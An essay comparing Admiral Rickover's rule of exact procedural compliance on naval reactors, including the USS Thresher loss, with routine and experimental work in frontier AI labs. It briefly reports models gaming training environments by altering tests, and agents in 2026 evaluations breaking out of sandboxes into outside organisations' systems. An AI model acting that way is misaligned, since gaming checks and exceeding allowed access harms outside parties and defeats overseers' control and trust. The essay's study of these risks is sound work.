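# Exact procedural compliance and exploratory research in frontier AI labs

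## Running a naval reactor and developing a frontier AI model

Exact compliance, or verbatim compliance, means carrying out every step of an approved written procedure in order, and changing nothing without approval from the right person. Admiral Hyman Rickover made it a working rule of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. A frontier AI lab, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, also runs large and expensive machinery that might do serious harm. But much of the lab's work consists of experiments, which people run because they do not know what the results will be, so it is not obvious how far a rule for reactor operators could apply.

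### Rickover and Naval Reactors

Rickover graduated from the US Naval Academy in 1922 and stayed on active duty for nearly 64 years. He was an engineer and never took part in combat. A submarine officer who had helped him in the early days wrote the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), an official history. The officer credits Rickover with extraordinarily dependable machinery and describes his interviews with young officer candidates as legendary for invective and unfairness. Rickover's peers in the navy tried to end his career by refusing to promote him above captain, which would have forced him to retire. In 1953 the Senate withheld approval of the whole list of new admirals until the Secretary of the Navy had a special board reverse that decision. Congress remained the real source of his power after that.

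Hyman Rickover's office, Naval Reactors, dates from 1948 according to *History of Naval Reactors*, and he led it until he retired on 31 January 1982. President Reagan signed an executive order the next day to make the arrangement permanent. The order (Reagan Library, 1982) sets the director's term at eight years and provides for a naval officer in the post to be nominated for the rank of admiral. A December 2025 statute, which Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) reproduces, keeps the order in force until the law changes.

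The office is responsible for naval nuclear propulsion from research and design through construction, testing and operation to final disposal, and for choosing and training the people. At the end of 2024, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) counted 97 reactors in operation and more than 7,600 reactor-years of experience (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year). Rickover wanted one person in charge of all of this because, he argued, nobody has responsibility when several people share it.

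He set out his methods most fully for a House subcommittee in May 1979, two months after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station. In his *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), he recalled that when design studies for a naval reactor plant began in the late 1940s, no standards, design guides or codes existed, so his engineers had to develop them. Technical people who knew the design wrote the operating manuals and kept changing them as they learned from other reactors in the fleet. The programme's procedures therefore came out of a development project.

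Rickover also told the subcommittee that no naval reactor had ever had an accident. He was describing his own programme, though he added that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate advisory committee reviewed the safety of the ships' operation. Even if the record is accepted in full, it is hard to say how much of it was due to exact compliance. Rickover thought this was a bad question. An admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept breaking down had once asked him for just one procedure, for identifying faulty equipment. The admiral got it, but it did not help him. Rickover explained that each element of the programme depended on all the others, and that anyone who picked out one as the key would fail. Anyone who wants to bring a single naval rule into an AI lab is doing more or less what that admiral did, and needs to answer Rickover's objection.

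### A watch on a submarine

A submarine's reactor operator spends each watch, or shift, in the manoeuvring room, in front of the instruments that show the reactor's condition. *In Rickover We Trust*, an informal and rather joking account, also places an electrical operator there, along with a throttleman, who controls how much steam reaches the engines. The engineering officer of the watch is in charge.

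The U.S. Navy's *Electronics Technician, Nuclear Power (ETN)* (2026), the official list of what these sailors must be able to do, describes the job as many small, definite actions. The operator starts the reactor up, shuts it down, and runs it while it is critical, meaning that the chain reaction sustains itself. The operator also adjusts the plant through its support systems, for example by adding or purifying coolant, and prepares and completes valve and component lineups, which are checklists of the position each part should be in. Before maintenance, sailors perform tag-outs, hanging tags on switches and valves that nobody may move during the work. Throughout, the operator studies the plant's readings for trends, since a slow drift can matter well before any alarm sounds.

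Very little happens for most of a watch. *In Rickover We Trust* describes the room as full of half-asleep submariners until an alarm comes in, when it becomes a noisy centre for handling a casualty, the naval word for an equipment failure or emergency. The Navy's list repeatedly includes casualty operations alongside startup, shutdown and normal running for each system. Somebody ashore has already thought about the failure and written a procedure for it, and the crew has drilled it.

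Exact procedural compliance on a naval reactor requires operators who know more than which switch to turn. In 1979, operators spent six months in a classroom and then 26 weeks at a prototype, a working reactor plant on land, before joining their first ship. Instructors at the prototype had students talk through an operation before doing it, and asked what each step was for and what would happen if they left it out. Still, the aim of this training is an uneventful watch, in which the operator learns nothing new about the reactor.

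### The work of a frontier AI lab

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters. Developers set these through training, not by hand. The work around training falls into roughly six overlapping kinds, and one engineer may do several of them in a week.

To prepare training data, developers collect text, code, images and other material, remove duplicates and unusable items, and convert the rest into a form that the training software can read. Most of these steps have a known result. An engineer who removes duplicates, for example, knows what the collection should look like afterwards and can check that it does. Engineers can't check their choice of mixture (how much code and how much of each language to include) in the same way, because the real test is to train a model on it and see how the model performs.

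**Launching and watching training runs.** A training run is one long computing job, on up to many thousands of chips, in which software repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to improve its outputs by some measure. For the largest models it can take weeks or months. Engineers settle the configuration, start the job and monitor it, checking that the error falls along the curve they predict from smaller runs. Because chips fail during the run, the software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from which the engineers can restart. This part of the lab's work looks most like standing a watch. Engineers know fairly well how the job should behave but much less about what the finished model will be able to do, which is partly what they are running the job to find out.

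**Building training environments.** Labs also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards the attempts that score well. A training environment is a simulated task with a scoring rule, such as a faulty computer program with tests that a repaired version must pass. Building another environment of a familiar type is close to ordinary software work, and the builder can specify the result. How a model will behave in it is less certain. A model may earn a high score without doing the task, for instance by altering the tests, and the builder cannot list every such route beforehand.

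**Evaluating models.** A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Labs often run it with the model's safeguards switched off, since a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure. In many of these tests the model works as an agent, using software tools to complete a task through a series of actions, such as running a command, reading the output and trying something else. It does so in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have no connection to the internet or to other systems. The staff may be familiar with their own steps. They load the model, start the sandbox, run the tasks and record the scores, much as they did for the previous model. But they don't know what the result will be, which is why they run the test. The best-known AI incidents of 2026, in which agents broke into the systems of outside organisations, began in evaluations of this kind.

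**Releasing models.** To release a model, engineers put it on servers that customers can reach, together with its filters and usage limits, often for a few users first and then for more. They know what a correct release looks like, and if something is wrong they can usually take the model down, unless the lab has published its parameters. How the public will use the model is also unknown in advance, but labs do not normally release a model to find that out.

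Research into new methods covers new model designs, training techniques, and ways to inspect or restrain what a model does. Its whole purpose is to learn what works. Researchers run many small experiments, expect a good number to fail, and adjust each one based on the last.

Labs also have AI agents carry out some steps of this work, including writing code, starting experiments and reading the results.

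A submarine crew know both the steps to follow and the result they should get. Staff in an AI lab often lack one or both. An evaluation can have fixed steps and an unknown result, while a research project may have neither fixed steps nor a result that anyone could specify beforehand.

### How the question came up

In *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022), a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety, Raymond Arnold asked whether companies that build dangerous AI could learn anything from high reliability organisations. Management researchers use this term for organisations that seldom fail even though they run very complex systems, where a failure would be catastrophic. The original studies looked at a nuclear power plant, air traffic control and a nuclear aircraft carrier.

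Arnold's doubt was about feedback. People who run reactors, carriers and hospitals are "attempting roughly the same thing" again and again, with the same outcome in mind, and a mistake is likely to cause an accident fairly soon. Feedback in AI research is much looser. Arnold suspected that the better comparison was with people who design new aircraft, whose designs mostly seem to work, than with people who handle aircraft every day. He thought dangerous biological research was another possible comparison, but he did not know where to look for material on either.

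Arnold's post is a limited source. He calls it rough notes from a "shallow dive", estimates that he spent about ten hours reading for it, and says that he found no strong takeaway. Others may well have made the point before him. His few lines on Rickover are full of "I think" and question marks, and for the management research he relies on a summary of one book, Weick and Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2001).

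That summary, which he reproduces, is a problem for anyone hoping to justify the naval rule in AI on this basis. It warns that planning can get in the way of a good response, and it recommends that decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Among the habits that make an organisation mindless, it lists pressing people "to do things the same way all the time", which is very nearly what Rickover demanded. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the summary's carrier example is about aircraft taking off and landing, and working on a flight deck in changing weather differs from running a reactor. Still, praise for the reliability of nuclear carriers does not necessarily support exact compliance.

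Most writing that compares AI with nuclear technology is about something other than operating a reactor. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four areas: the early development of transformative technologies, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last comes close to the running of a plant. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and partly controlled by private actors. Hatz replies that the comparison can still supply useful concepts, cautionary lessons and bolder proposals, and that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful.

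Arnold's distinction between repeating a task and designing something new seems right, but he draws it between whole organisations, with reactors and carriers on one side and AI companies on the other. Each organisation does both kinds of work. Naval Reactors does research, and Rickover told Congress that the land prototypes existed primarily as research and test facilities, with sailors training on them when the engineers did not need them for tests. Engineers at an AI lab restart failed training jobs and learn within minutes whether the restart worked. The comparison therefore has to be made task by task. It remains open whether a rule of exact compliance can govern an experiment that nobody has run before, and which tasks in a frontier AI lab are routine enough for such a rule.

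## What exact compliance requires, and the duty to stop

Exact compliance requires the operator to follow the procedure as written, so the people who write it have a duty to fix any bad steps that the operator isn't allowed to improve.

In his 1979 statement Rickover called for "strict compliance with detailed operating and casualty procedures". DVIDS's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program Adm. Rickover Principles* (2023), a graphic from the US military's media service, lists this among fifteen principles as "verbatim compliance with approved technical procedures". Because the procedures must be "approved", operators have to follow a document that somebody with authority has accepted, not a colleague's notes or the way the last crew did it.

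### The cycle, from writing to correction

The cycle starts with the engineers who write and approve the procedure. Rickover's engineers could test a land prototype of the same design as the ship's plant, including under the sudden changes in power that the ship would later meet. By the time a crew received a procedure, somebody had probably seen a very similar plant go through the same operation.

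At sea, the operator takes the steps in order and checks that each had the expected effect. Burnham, a retired navy commander, adds in *Learning from a zero-incident industry*, an article for oil industry readers, that sailors had to read an instruction back word for word before anyone touched a control.

Suppose the next step is to open a valve, and the valve is stuck. The operator can see another valve, on a parallel pipe, that would let through the same amount of water. Opening that valve or going on to the next step would be a deviation, which means any departure from the approved procedure, whether or not it does harm. The duty to stop requires the operator to stop, put the plant in a safe state (a condition in which people can leave it while they decide what to do) and report the problem. The duty also applies when the operator can carry out the step but gets the wrong result, for example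 if the valve opens but a pressure that should rise doesn't.

Rickover's statement does not spell out this duty, although it is hard to see what else an operator could do under his rule. Burnham comes closer, writing that crews sent a suspect procedure for review and that nobody could depart from it without formal approval from the chain of command. He also thinks that a crew with a shared plan was more likely to stop work early when it began to go wrong. Burnham had joined a consultancy and was recommending naval methods to another industry, so his tidy account is better evidence of what the rule was than of how often crews followed it.

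How safe it is for an operator to stop depends a good deal on the machine. Rickover's engineers designed their plants to handle expected changes in power without immediate action by the operator, and to keep running if one component failed, so an operator who stops has some time to think. A duty to stop is dangerous if the machine goes wrong as soon as its operator hesitates.

Someone with authority then approves a changed step, or orders a repair so that the original step works, and the crew carries on. The commanding officer also had to write directly to Rickover about any equipment malfunction, operating difficulty or deviation, explaining what had happened, why, and what the crew had done about it. Rickover said he read every report. His staff compared them to see whether several plants had the same trouble, and he told Congress that investigating seemingly trivial failures had often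 led to changes that prevented something worse. Exact compliance would preserve every mistake in the manual if nobody corrected them. The corrections from these reports went into the manuals for every plant, and if necessary the engineers changed the design or the training too.

Rickover had crews checked for compliance. His representatives in shipyards and at the prototypes stood "monitor watches", observing crews at work, particularly at night. He wanted these watches to last at least two hours, so that the crew would stop noticing the visitor and behave normally. Separate examining boards carried out more than 180 inspections a year of ships and their support facilities.

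### What it is easy to confuse with the rule

An operator who follows the intent of a procedure works out what its author wanted and achieves it by any available route. When the valve sticks, this operator opens the parallel one, usually without harm. But the author may have known something about the second pipe that the operator doesn't, perhaps that another system needs the water. Under exact compliance, the operator refers the decision to someone who can look this up. The delay is a loss whenever the operator's own choice would have been right.

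Many checklists are only reminders. A person who already knows the job uses the list to catch anything they forgot, and may reorder the items or add some. Naval operators also use checklists, such as valve lineups, but Rickover had no faith in them as a cure. He said the admiral who asked him for a single procedure did not have "the vaguest understanding" of his problem and wanted a check-off list that would magically solve it.

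Exact compliance can look very like blind obedience. The prototype instructors' questions about the purpose of each step were meant to prevent blind obedience, as was much of the other training. Students at the nuclear power school had to write essays, define terms and do calculations, with no multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. At the prototype, they traced the pipes of each system through the plant by hand and then drew the system from memory. Burnham describes a "questioning attitude", in which every member of the crew keeps asking what the worst thing that could happen is, which deviation is most likely, what its first signs would be and what they would do about it.

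Understanding the plant is useful even to someone who isn't allowed to improvise. A sailor needs to know what turning a switch should do. Otherwise he can't tell when it has had the wrong effect, and he will go on to the next step in good faith when he should stop. Requiring both understanding and exact compliance is slightly odd, because the people who understand a plant best are also the most likely to think they know better than the manual. That may be one reason Rickover sent so many inspectors.

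### How closely operators use the page

An operator can comply exactly without reading every procedure from the page while working. Civil nuclear plants in the United States commonly assign each procedure one of three grades of use.

| Grade | What the worker does with the document |
|---|---|
| Continuous use | Keeps it in hand, reads each step before doing it and marks it off afterwards |
| Reference use | May do several steps from memory, and goes back to the document to confirm that they are right and that nothing is missing |
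| Information use | May do the whole task from training and experience, with the document available to consult |

Plants generally reserve continuous use for work that is complicated, rare or hard to undo, and information use for simple, frequent jobs. The grade determines how closely a worker must consult the document, but every step is required whatever the grade. A worker who does a simple task from memory and gets a step wrong has still deviated from the procedure.

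### Casualty procedures

The stuck valve was an easy case because nothing was getting worse while the operator waited for an answer. In a fire or a flood, a crew can't wait for engineers on shore to approve a change, so casualty procedures are approved in advance. The crew stop normal operation and switch to the approved casualty procedure, which should bring them to a safe state.

In Rickover's account of the practice drills, the ship's engineer officer writes a guide to each one, covering how it will start, what it should achieve and who will monitor it. The commanding officer must approve the guide and each use of it. Some drills are a surprise, but the crew hear about others well in advance, especially difficult ones they haven't done before. If the real failure would endanger the ship, the monitors produce only its symptoms. They correct mistakes on the spot, and some are assigned specifically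 to prevent any action that could put the reactor at risk. Afterwards they go over what everyone did, using the operating manuals. Rickover worried that a badly run drill would train a crew to do the wrong thing.

Casualty procedures only work for failures that somebody has foreseen, and they have to leave the whole ship safe as well as the reactor. Rickover knew that a state that was safe for the reactor could be dangerous for the ship. When he explained why he would not train beginners on simulators, he pointed out that a mistake could shut down the reactor of a submerged submarine. With an enemy nearby, the crew could not surface and regroup.

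### The safety record Rickover reported

In May 1979 Rickover was responsible for 153 reactors, most of them in the navy's 127 nuclear-powered ships. He told the subcommittee that the ships had travelled over 40 million miles since Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, put to sea in 1955, and had accumulated more than 1,800 reactor-years of operation. He counted 26 accident-free years, starting from the first run of the Nautilus prototype.

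A record of 1,800 reactor-years without an accident is fairly good evidence against a high accident rate, but it can't rule out a moderate one. If accidents happened at random, at a steady average rate of one in every 600 reactor-years, a programme would still have about one chance in twenty of completing 1,800 reactor-years without an accident.

It also doesn't show what exact compliance contributed, because so much else was different about these reactors. Engineers designed for the worst conditions they thought credible, where others might have designed for average or probable ones. They used materials with a known history and provided backups for important parts. Rickover interviewed every officer candidate himself. About 12 per cent of officers and 20 per cent of enlisted students then failed the year of training on academic grounds, and those who passed had to requalify every two years,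 however often they stood watch. Isolating the effect of exact compliance would require a group of naval reactors with the same designs and equally good crews but looser procedural rules, and no such group existed.

Rickover didn't claim to have isolated it either. He warned the subcommittee that they could not solve their problems by "specifying compliance with one or two simple procedures". He said he did not know a better way than his own, but he did not claim it was the only one. The closest his statement comes to a comparison is the story of the admiral who borrowed one procedure without success. It's a single anecdote, and it favors his own system, but it suggests that one procedure does little without the rest.

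The record is also limited to reactors. Rickover's count did not include a nuclear submarine that sank in 1963 with everyone aboard, probably after its reactor had shut down.

### The loss of USS Thresher

USS Thresher was the first of a new class of attack submarines. It left Kittery, Maine, on 9 April 1963 with 129 men aboard to carry out deep-diving tests about 220 miles off Massachusetts, according to *USS Thresher* (2023) by NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the navy's ships. The submarine had just spent nine months in a shipyard. It sank on 10 April, and nobody survived.

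A naval court of inquiry thought seawater had probably entered the engine room through a hole two to five inches across, and that an electrical problem had shut the reactor down automatically. The air system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks was then too weak to bring the submarine up. The court also blamed the operating procedures for limiting the effects of flooding and of losing reactor power, which it called "inadequate". A 2023 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a private association with a naval readership, reproduces this opinion. The navy released the court's record only after a volunteer research team sued for it.

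After a scram, an emergency reactor shutdown, the procedure was to cut off steam to the engine room. This helps protect the reactor, because drawing steam after it has stopped producing power cools the plant quickly. But it also stops the main engines and the turbine generators that supply most of the electricity. The reactor still holds heat after a scram, and its fuel goes on producing a little more. Rickover testified that this heat could make enough steam, for a few minutes, to drive a submarine to the surface. Naval Reactors had already developed a procedure for using it, which Rickover had authorised for USS George Washington, a missile submarine, but not for the Thresher class, which dived much deeper. After Thresher sank, the navy approved the procedure for all nuclear submarines. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the released documents don't explain why the navy hadn't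 done so earlier.

The navy's revision, as described here, is about steam from a reactor that stays shut down, although people sometimes call it a faster way to restart the reactor. Neither the 2023 article nor a 2021 U.S. Naval Institute article by members of the team that sued gives a time for restarting Thresher's reactor.

The sources differ on how the engines lost steam. U.S. Naval Institute's *Unraveling the Thresher's Story* (2017) reports that Thresher had an unusual arrangement in which the main steam valves closed automatically in a scram. The two later articles attribute the loss of steam to the written procedure. Both explanations may be right, but which one applies affects what the case shows about compliance. If the valves closed automatically, the engines would have lost steam whatever the crew did next, and the crew would have had to break the procedure to restore it.

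Even the shutdown is an inference from underwater sound recordings. Bruce Rule, the analyst who briefed the court on them, was sure that the reactor's coolant pumps had stopped, which would normally mean a scram. The chart he showed the court is missing. Naval Reactors considered the recordings inconclusive, according to a 2018 article from the U.S. Naval Institute. Rule also said that the recordings lacked the strong sounds he would expect from major flooding, and the ship accompanying Thresher heard none either. The research team therefore suspects that smaller leaks, and a failure to pump out enough water on the way down, made the submarine too heavy.

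It's also uncertain whether a few minutes of propulsion from the steam would have saved anyone. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Thresher was about 20,000 pounds too heavy as it passed 1,300 feet. When the navy tested the ballast air system on a sister ship, ice formed on strainers in the air lines and blocked the flow.

We can't say that the crew died because they obeyed the manual, since nobody knows what the reactor officer's assistant did or whether he had any choice. The 2017 article leans a little towards that explanation. It notes that the most experienced reactor officer, Lieutenant Raymond McCoole, had stayed at home to look after his wife, and that his assistant had just come from retraining, where instructors emphasised the rules that protect the reactor. Perhaps McCoole would have tried to keep the steam on.

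The failures on shore are better documented. Thresher's maximum operating depth was reportedly 1,300 feet, but its emergency procedures came from earlier submarines limited to about 700. Engineers did not finish a computer study of how to recover from an emergency at 1,300 feet until some months after the sinking. The new captain and his second-in-command wrote the plan for the fatal dive. Neither had experience with deep-diving submarines, and according to the U.S. Naval Institute article, no senior leader in their chain of command reviewed the plan.

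The speed of the reactor's pumps is a similar case. At a meeting in April 1961, a few hours before Thresher's original sea trials, officers decided to run the pumps fast during deep dives, so that the submarine could accelerate to the surface if it had to. Rickover attended and agreed. The pumps could run on the battery at slow speed, but at fast speed they depended on the turbine generators, so if the generators stopped, the pumps would stop and the reactor would scram. The fast-speed policy was still in force in 1963, and the navy gave submarines no guidance to use slow speed until the court recommended it.

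The navy had an earlier chance to stop, while Thresher was in the shipyard and about as safe as a submarine can be. It ordered ultrasonic tests of pipe joints that the yard had not otherwise worked on. Workers tested 145 of more than 3,000, and 14 per cent failed. The duty to stop exists for results like this, but the navy left the remaining joints untested to avoid further delay. Many senior officers believed that a joint must be sound if it had survived more than 40 trips to test depth. Rickover was worried enough about joints of this type to have all those in the reactor plant replaced with welded ones, but he did not control the rest of the ship. The dispute about flooding includes whether any of these joints leaked on the last dive.

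Thresher exposes a weakness in exact compliance. The rule moves decisions from operators to the people who approve procedures, so if those people are wrong, every crew will make the same mistake. A crew that sees the mistake has no authority to do anything else. Crews can get the manual corrected through the navy's reporting system, but that takes weeks or months, which is too slow to help a sinking submarine.

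The navy responded mostly by giving crews better approved procedures and better equipment. It extended the steam procedure to every nuclear submarine and set up SubSafe, a programme that sets strict construction and testing standards for the hull and other systems critical to a submarine's survival. Rules can also include an emergency exception. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows civil plants to depart from their licence conditions if the public needs immediate protection and no adequate action within those conditions is apparent. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure. The drawback is that people under pressure will sometimes see an emergency where there isn't one, and will depart from a procedure that would have worked. On Thresher, the crew would not have had to invent much under such an exception, because Naval Reactors had already worked out how to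 use the steam. But the officer on watch would have needed to know about that method and be able to reopen the valves in time.

Either way, the duty to stop depends on someone having worked out beforehand where it is safe to stop. A scram puts a reactor in a safe state, and on land that is usually safe for everyone nearby. It was not safe for the crew of a submarine at 1,300 feet that was too heavy to float and could not empty its tanks.

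## What makes a task routine enough for an exact procedure

An engineer can write an exact procedure only for a task that somebody already understands well. Rickover's staff could get that understanding from a land prototype, but the navy did not yet have it for an emergency at Thresher's depth.

"Routine" usually describes a well-understood task, but people also use it for work that is merely frequent or dull. AI labs do plenty of frequent work whose outcome nobody can predict. Researchers who study organisations and human error have tried to be more exact.

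### Exceptions, and how workers resolve them

In *A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations* (1967), the sociologist Charles Perrow compared organisations by the work they did on their raw material, whether steel or people. He asked how many exceptions the work involved, meaning cases the usual methods didn't cover. He also asked whether workers had a known method for resolving exceptions or had to rely on experience, intuition and guesswork. He combined the answers into four kinds of work and gave an industrial example of each.

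| | Workers have a known method for exceptions | Workers have no known method |
|---|---|---|
| Few exceptions | Routine (bulk steel, screws and bolts) | Craft (speciality glass) |
| Many exceptions | Engineering (heavy machinery) | Non-routine (aerospace) |

Exact compliance best suits routine work, where exceptions are rare and staff can resolve them by a known method. Engineering work produces exceptions all the time, but staff can resolve each one by calculating or looking something up, so a procedure can at least specify the method. Craft work is easy to mistake for routine work because exceptions are rare. A glassmaker may go weeks without one, but when one comes, even an experienced glassmaker may be unable to write down how to deal with it.

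A task can also move around the table. Operating a naval reactor became routine only as Rickover's engineers learned more about the plants.

Perrow classified organisations, so his scheme needs some adapting to fit single tasks. He also had no reason to ask whether an operator can see that a step has gone wrong or whether it is safe to stop, and both matter a great deal on a submarine.

### Errors in familiar and unfamiliar work

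Jens Rasmussen's *Skills, rules, and knowledge; signals, signs, and symbols* (1983) distinguishes skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based performance in individual workers. The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Handbook* (2009), written for staff at the department's facilities, explains these three types of performance and gives error rates for them.

Skill-based work consists of highly practised actions that need little conscious thought, such as opening a valve or hanging a tag. People switch to rule-based work when they notice that something has changed and they have a rule for it, in memory or on paper, of the form "if these are the symptoms, do this." Responding to an alarm is usually rule-based. In knowledge-based work, no skill or rule fits, so the person has to reason from general principles. The name is misleading because the person lacks knowledge, and the Department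 of Energy suggests that "lack of knowledge" mode might be better.

In one of the department's examples, a worker at a processing plant opens and closes valves almost automatically until an alarm sounds. He then reads the dials, matches what he sees to a known cause and applies the known remedy. If that fails and no other rule fits, he has to rely on his knowledge of chemistry or engineering. Under exact compliance, he would leave that last stage to somebody with more time and better information. Someone still has to do that thinking, and the department counts reviewing a procedure for a change of intent as knowledge-based.

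The typical mistakes differ too. In skill-based work they come from inattention, and in knowledge-based work from a wrong picture of the system. In rule-based work, people misread the situation and apply a good rule where it doesn't belong. For example, a technician who knew that car tyres take 32 to 35 pounds per square inch once filled a small temporary spare to 35, when it needed 55 to 60.

According to the department, the chance of error is under 1 in 10,000 for skill-based work in ideal conditions, about 1 in 1,000 for rule-based work, and between 1 in 10 and 1 in 2 for knowledge-based work. If those figures were right, an operator following a 50-step procedure by rule would have about a 5 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. Improvising a single step would add more risk than the other 49 steps combined. That is a strong argument for a duty to stop, so the basis for the figures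 is worth checking.

According to the department's endnotes, the skill-based figure comes from a British government committee's 1991 report on nuclear safety. The rule-based figure comes from the 1983 edition of a manual that Swain and Guttmann wrote at Sandia Laboratories for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, first issued for comment as *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). For knowledge-based work, the department cites a February 1997 conversation with James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error. Reason reportedly said that the chances were roughly a toss-up "if you're good", and worse otherwise. That makes 1 in 2 the best case and does not support 1 in 10.

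The department also classes 25 per cent of all errors in the nuclear industry as skill-based, 60 per cent as rule-based and 15 per cent as knowledge-based. These figures come from a consultancy's internal study. The department cites a newspaper article called "Hypnotherapy" for its claim that people spend about 90 per cent of their day on skill-based activity.

The ranking is still believable, since few people would expect to do better at an unfamiliar problem than at a familiar one. But nobody should use these rates in a risk estimate for an AI lab. Even if they are roughly right for nuclear plants, they come from a very different mix of work. Rule-based errors are four times as common there as knowledge-based ones, although each rule-based task is 100 to 500 times less likely to go wrong, so nuclear workers must do between 400 and 2,000 rule-based tasks for every knowledge-based one. It's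 hard to imagine a research team with a ratio close to that.

Research includes skill-based and rule-based work. The department warns its own laboratories against treating research as entirely knowledge-based, arguing that a controlled experiment depends on people keeping most things the same, which takes a lot of skill-based and rule-based work. Yet a few lines later it lists "conducting scientific experiments" as knowledge-based. Both are probably true of different parts of the same experiment. For example, a chemist prepares a sample by rule and has to think hard only when the result makes no sense.

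### The dispute over rules

Safety researchers disagree about whether good workers follow rules exactly even in familiar work. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews the research since 1986 and finds two opposed views. On the top-down view, rules are fixed, comprehensive limits that managers impose on workers' choices, and managers should suppress violations as bad behaviour. On the bottom-up view, rules are patterns that skilled workers build up locally, and much of their competence lies in adapting these rules to the case at hand.

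Rickover clearly belonged to the top-down school, although his manuals changed often. In a companion paper, Hale and Borys try to learn from both views and treat monitoring and adapting rules as the central part of managing them.

The case for adapting rules starts from the fact that no set of procedures is complete. Anyone who follows every step blindly will eventually carry out a mistake in the manual, yet the manual is still the best available guide to a tricky job. In *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, the sociologist Mathilde Bourrier (1996) examined how staff dealt with this problem at plants that both required "verbatim compliance". She interviewed and observed staff in 1992 and 1993, concentrating on scheduled outages, when a plant stops generating to refuel and crews carry out hundreds of repairs and tests on a tight timetable.

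The plant she calls A1 had as many engineers assigned to maintenance procedures as it had foremen, and during outages the engineers worked in the foremen's offices. A worker whose procedure didn't fit told the foreman, who couldn't change it either and took it to an engineer who could. Both the foreman and the engineer signed the change, and the process usually took very little time.

At the other plant, A2, foremen wrote the changes themselves with their crews. A committee of senior managers reviewed all changes and had to approve in advance any that affected equipment important for safety. It met most mornings and could meet at any time if needed. The managers paid less attention to technical detail than to how the foreman and crew had decided that the procedure needed changing.

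Bourrier found that workers at both American plants followed their procedures, which she had not expected. The theory she was using predicts that workers never strictly obey formal rules and quietly bend them to their own advantage. At a French plant, she had seen workers show their competence by filling gaps in the procedures on their own initiative. But a mechanic at A2 told her that "if you fail to follow it you're in big trouble", so most of the time the crew had to get the procedure changed.

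The study covers only two plants, and it can't show that compliance made either safer, because Bourrier did not compare accident rates. She also credits the French plant with an impressive safety record, which counts against the idea that a nuclear plant needs exact compliance to be safe. Her account is more useful on what makes exact compliance bearable. Both American plants paid for people who could correct a procedure while the crew waited. If approval had been slow, workers would have had a reason to bypass the rule, and A2's managers designed their committee with that in mind.

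People who defend strict compliance think enthusiasm for adapting rules has gone too far. AMSJ's *Rules*, a blog post for readers in mine safety, reports that Professor Andrew Hopkins wants a shift back from risk management towards compliance. One argument for this is that workers on the spot see only part of the system. A foreman at A1 told Bourrier that many of the systems were too complex for his own technicians. Experience can also mislead, because a worker who adapts a rule without incident learns that the change was safe, when it may have been safe only that day.

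The blog post also offers some support for the other side. It suggests that people are more likely to follow a few specific rules for high-risk situations than broad rules, which tend to seem optional. For example, most drivers have broken a speed limit because it seemed unrealistic for that road.

The top-down view depends on an engineer who knows the work well enough to write the correct steps, and the bottom-up view depends on a worker with enough practice to know when to vary them. For an experiment that nobody has run before, there may be no such engineer or worker. In that case, relying on skilled staff's judgement is a weaker alternative to a procedure than it would be in a nuclear plant's maintenance shop.

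### Five conditions for an exact procedure

A task is routine enough for exact compliance if it meets five conditions:

1. People know the correct steps before the task starts.
2. They can state the expected result of each step.
3. The operator can see a mismatch in time to act on it.
4. Stopping leads to a safe state.
5. The task recurs often enough for people to correct the procedure.

These requirements come from reasoning about how the rule works, not from experiments. Perrow's and Rasmussen's work mostly supports the requirement to know the steps. The other requirements concern what happens when the document is wrong, as it sometimes will be.

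If a procedure doesn't state the expected result, the operator can notice a problem only when a step is impossible to carry out. The operator also needs to be able to see the actual result. The Department of Energy's list of conditions that make errors likely includes "hidden system response", where a worker can't see what the equipment did after he touched it, and having no other instrument to check against. How soon the operator must see a mismatch depends on how quickly harm would follow. An hour's delay may be fine for a slow chemical process but too long for an agent that can send a thousand messages in that time.

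A safe stopping point does little good if people are afraid to use it. Bourrier mentions that on American aircraft carriers, deckhands of any rank can halt everything if they think the ship or its people are at risk, and that their superiors praise them even when they are wrong.

Repetition is needed partly because rare faults take many runs to appear. If a procedure has a fault that shows up in one run out of ten, the chance that someone has met it is about 65 per cent after ten runs and reaches 90 per cent after 22. For a fault that shows up once in a hundred runs, reaching 90 per cent takes about 230. One crew might never do a task that often, so it helped that Rickover's staff pooled the reports from every ship. An AI lab could do the same across its teams, as long as they use the same procedure.

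All five conditions are matters of degree. Whether a task is routine enough also depends on how much work counts as one task, since a long job that does not qualify often contains shorter tasks that do.

### Why danger is a separate question

Severity of harm isn't one of the conditions, because knowing that a task is dangerous doesn't help anyone work out the correct steps. The Department of Energy classes the use of an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant as rule-based, even though the work is dangerous. Someone working out why an office printer has stopped may have only guesses to go on, though the task is harmless. If a lab writes a detailed procedure for a dangerous task that it doesn't understand, its staff may follow every step and feel safer than they are.

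The severity of a possible error affects how much protection a task needs. The department points out that the same error can be harmless hundreds of times and then cause a serious accident, depending on the number and quality of other controls. It considers procedures among the less reliable controls because they depend on people, and where an error must be prevented, it prefers physical controls, such as an interlock that blocks the wrong action. For a dangerous task that fails the five conditions, a lab could likewise limit what can physically happen, or not do the task at all.

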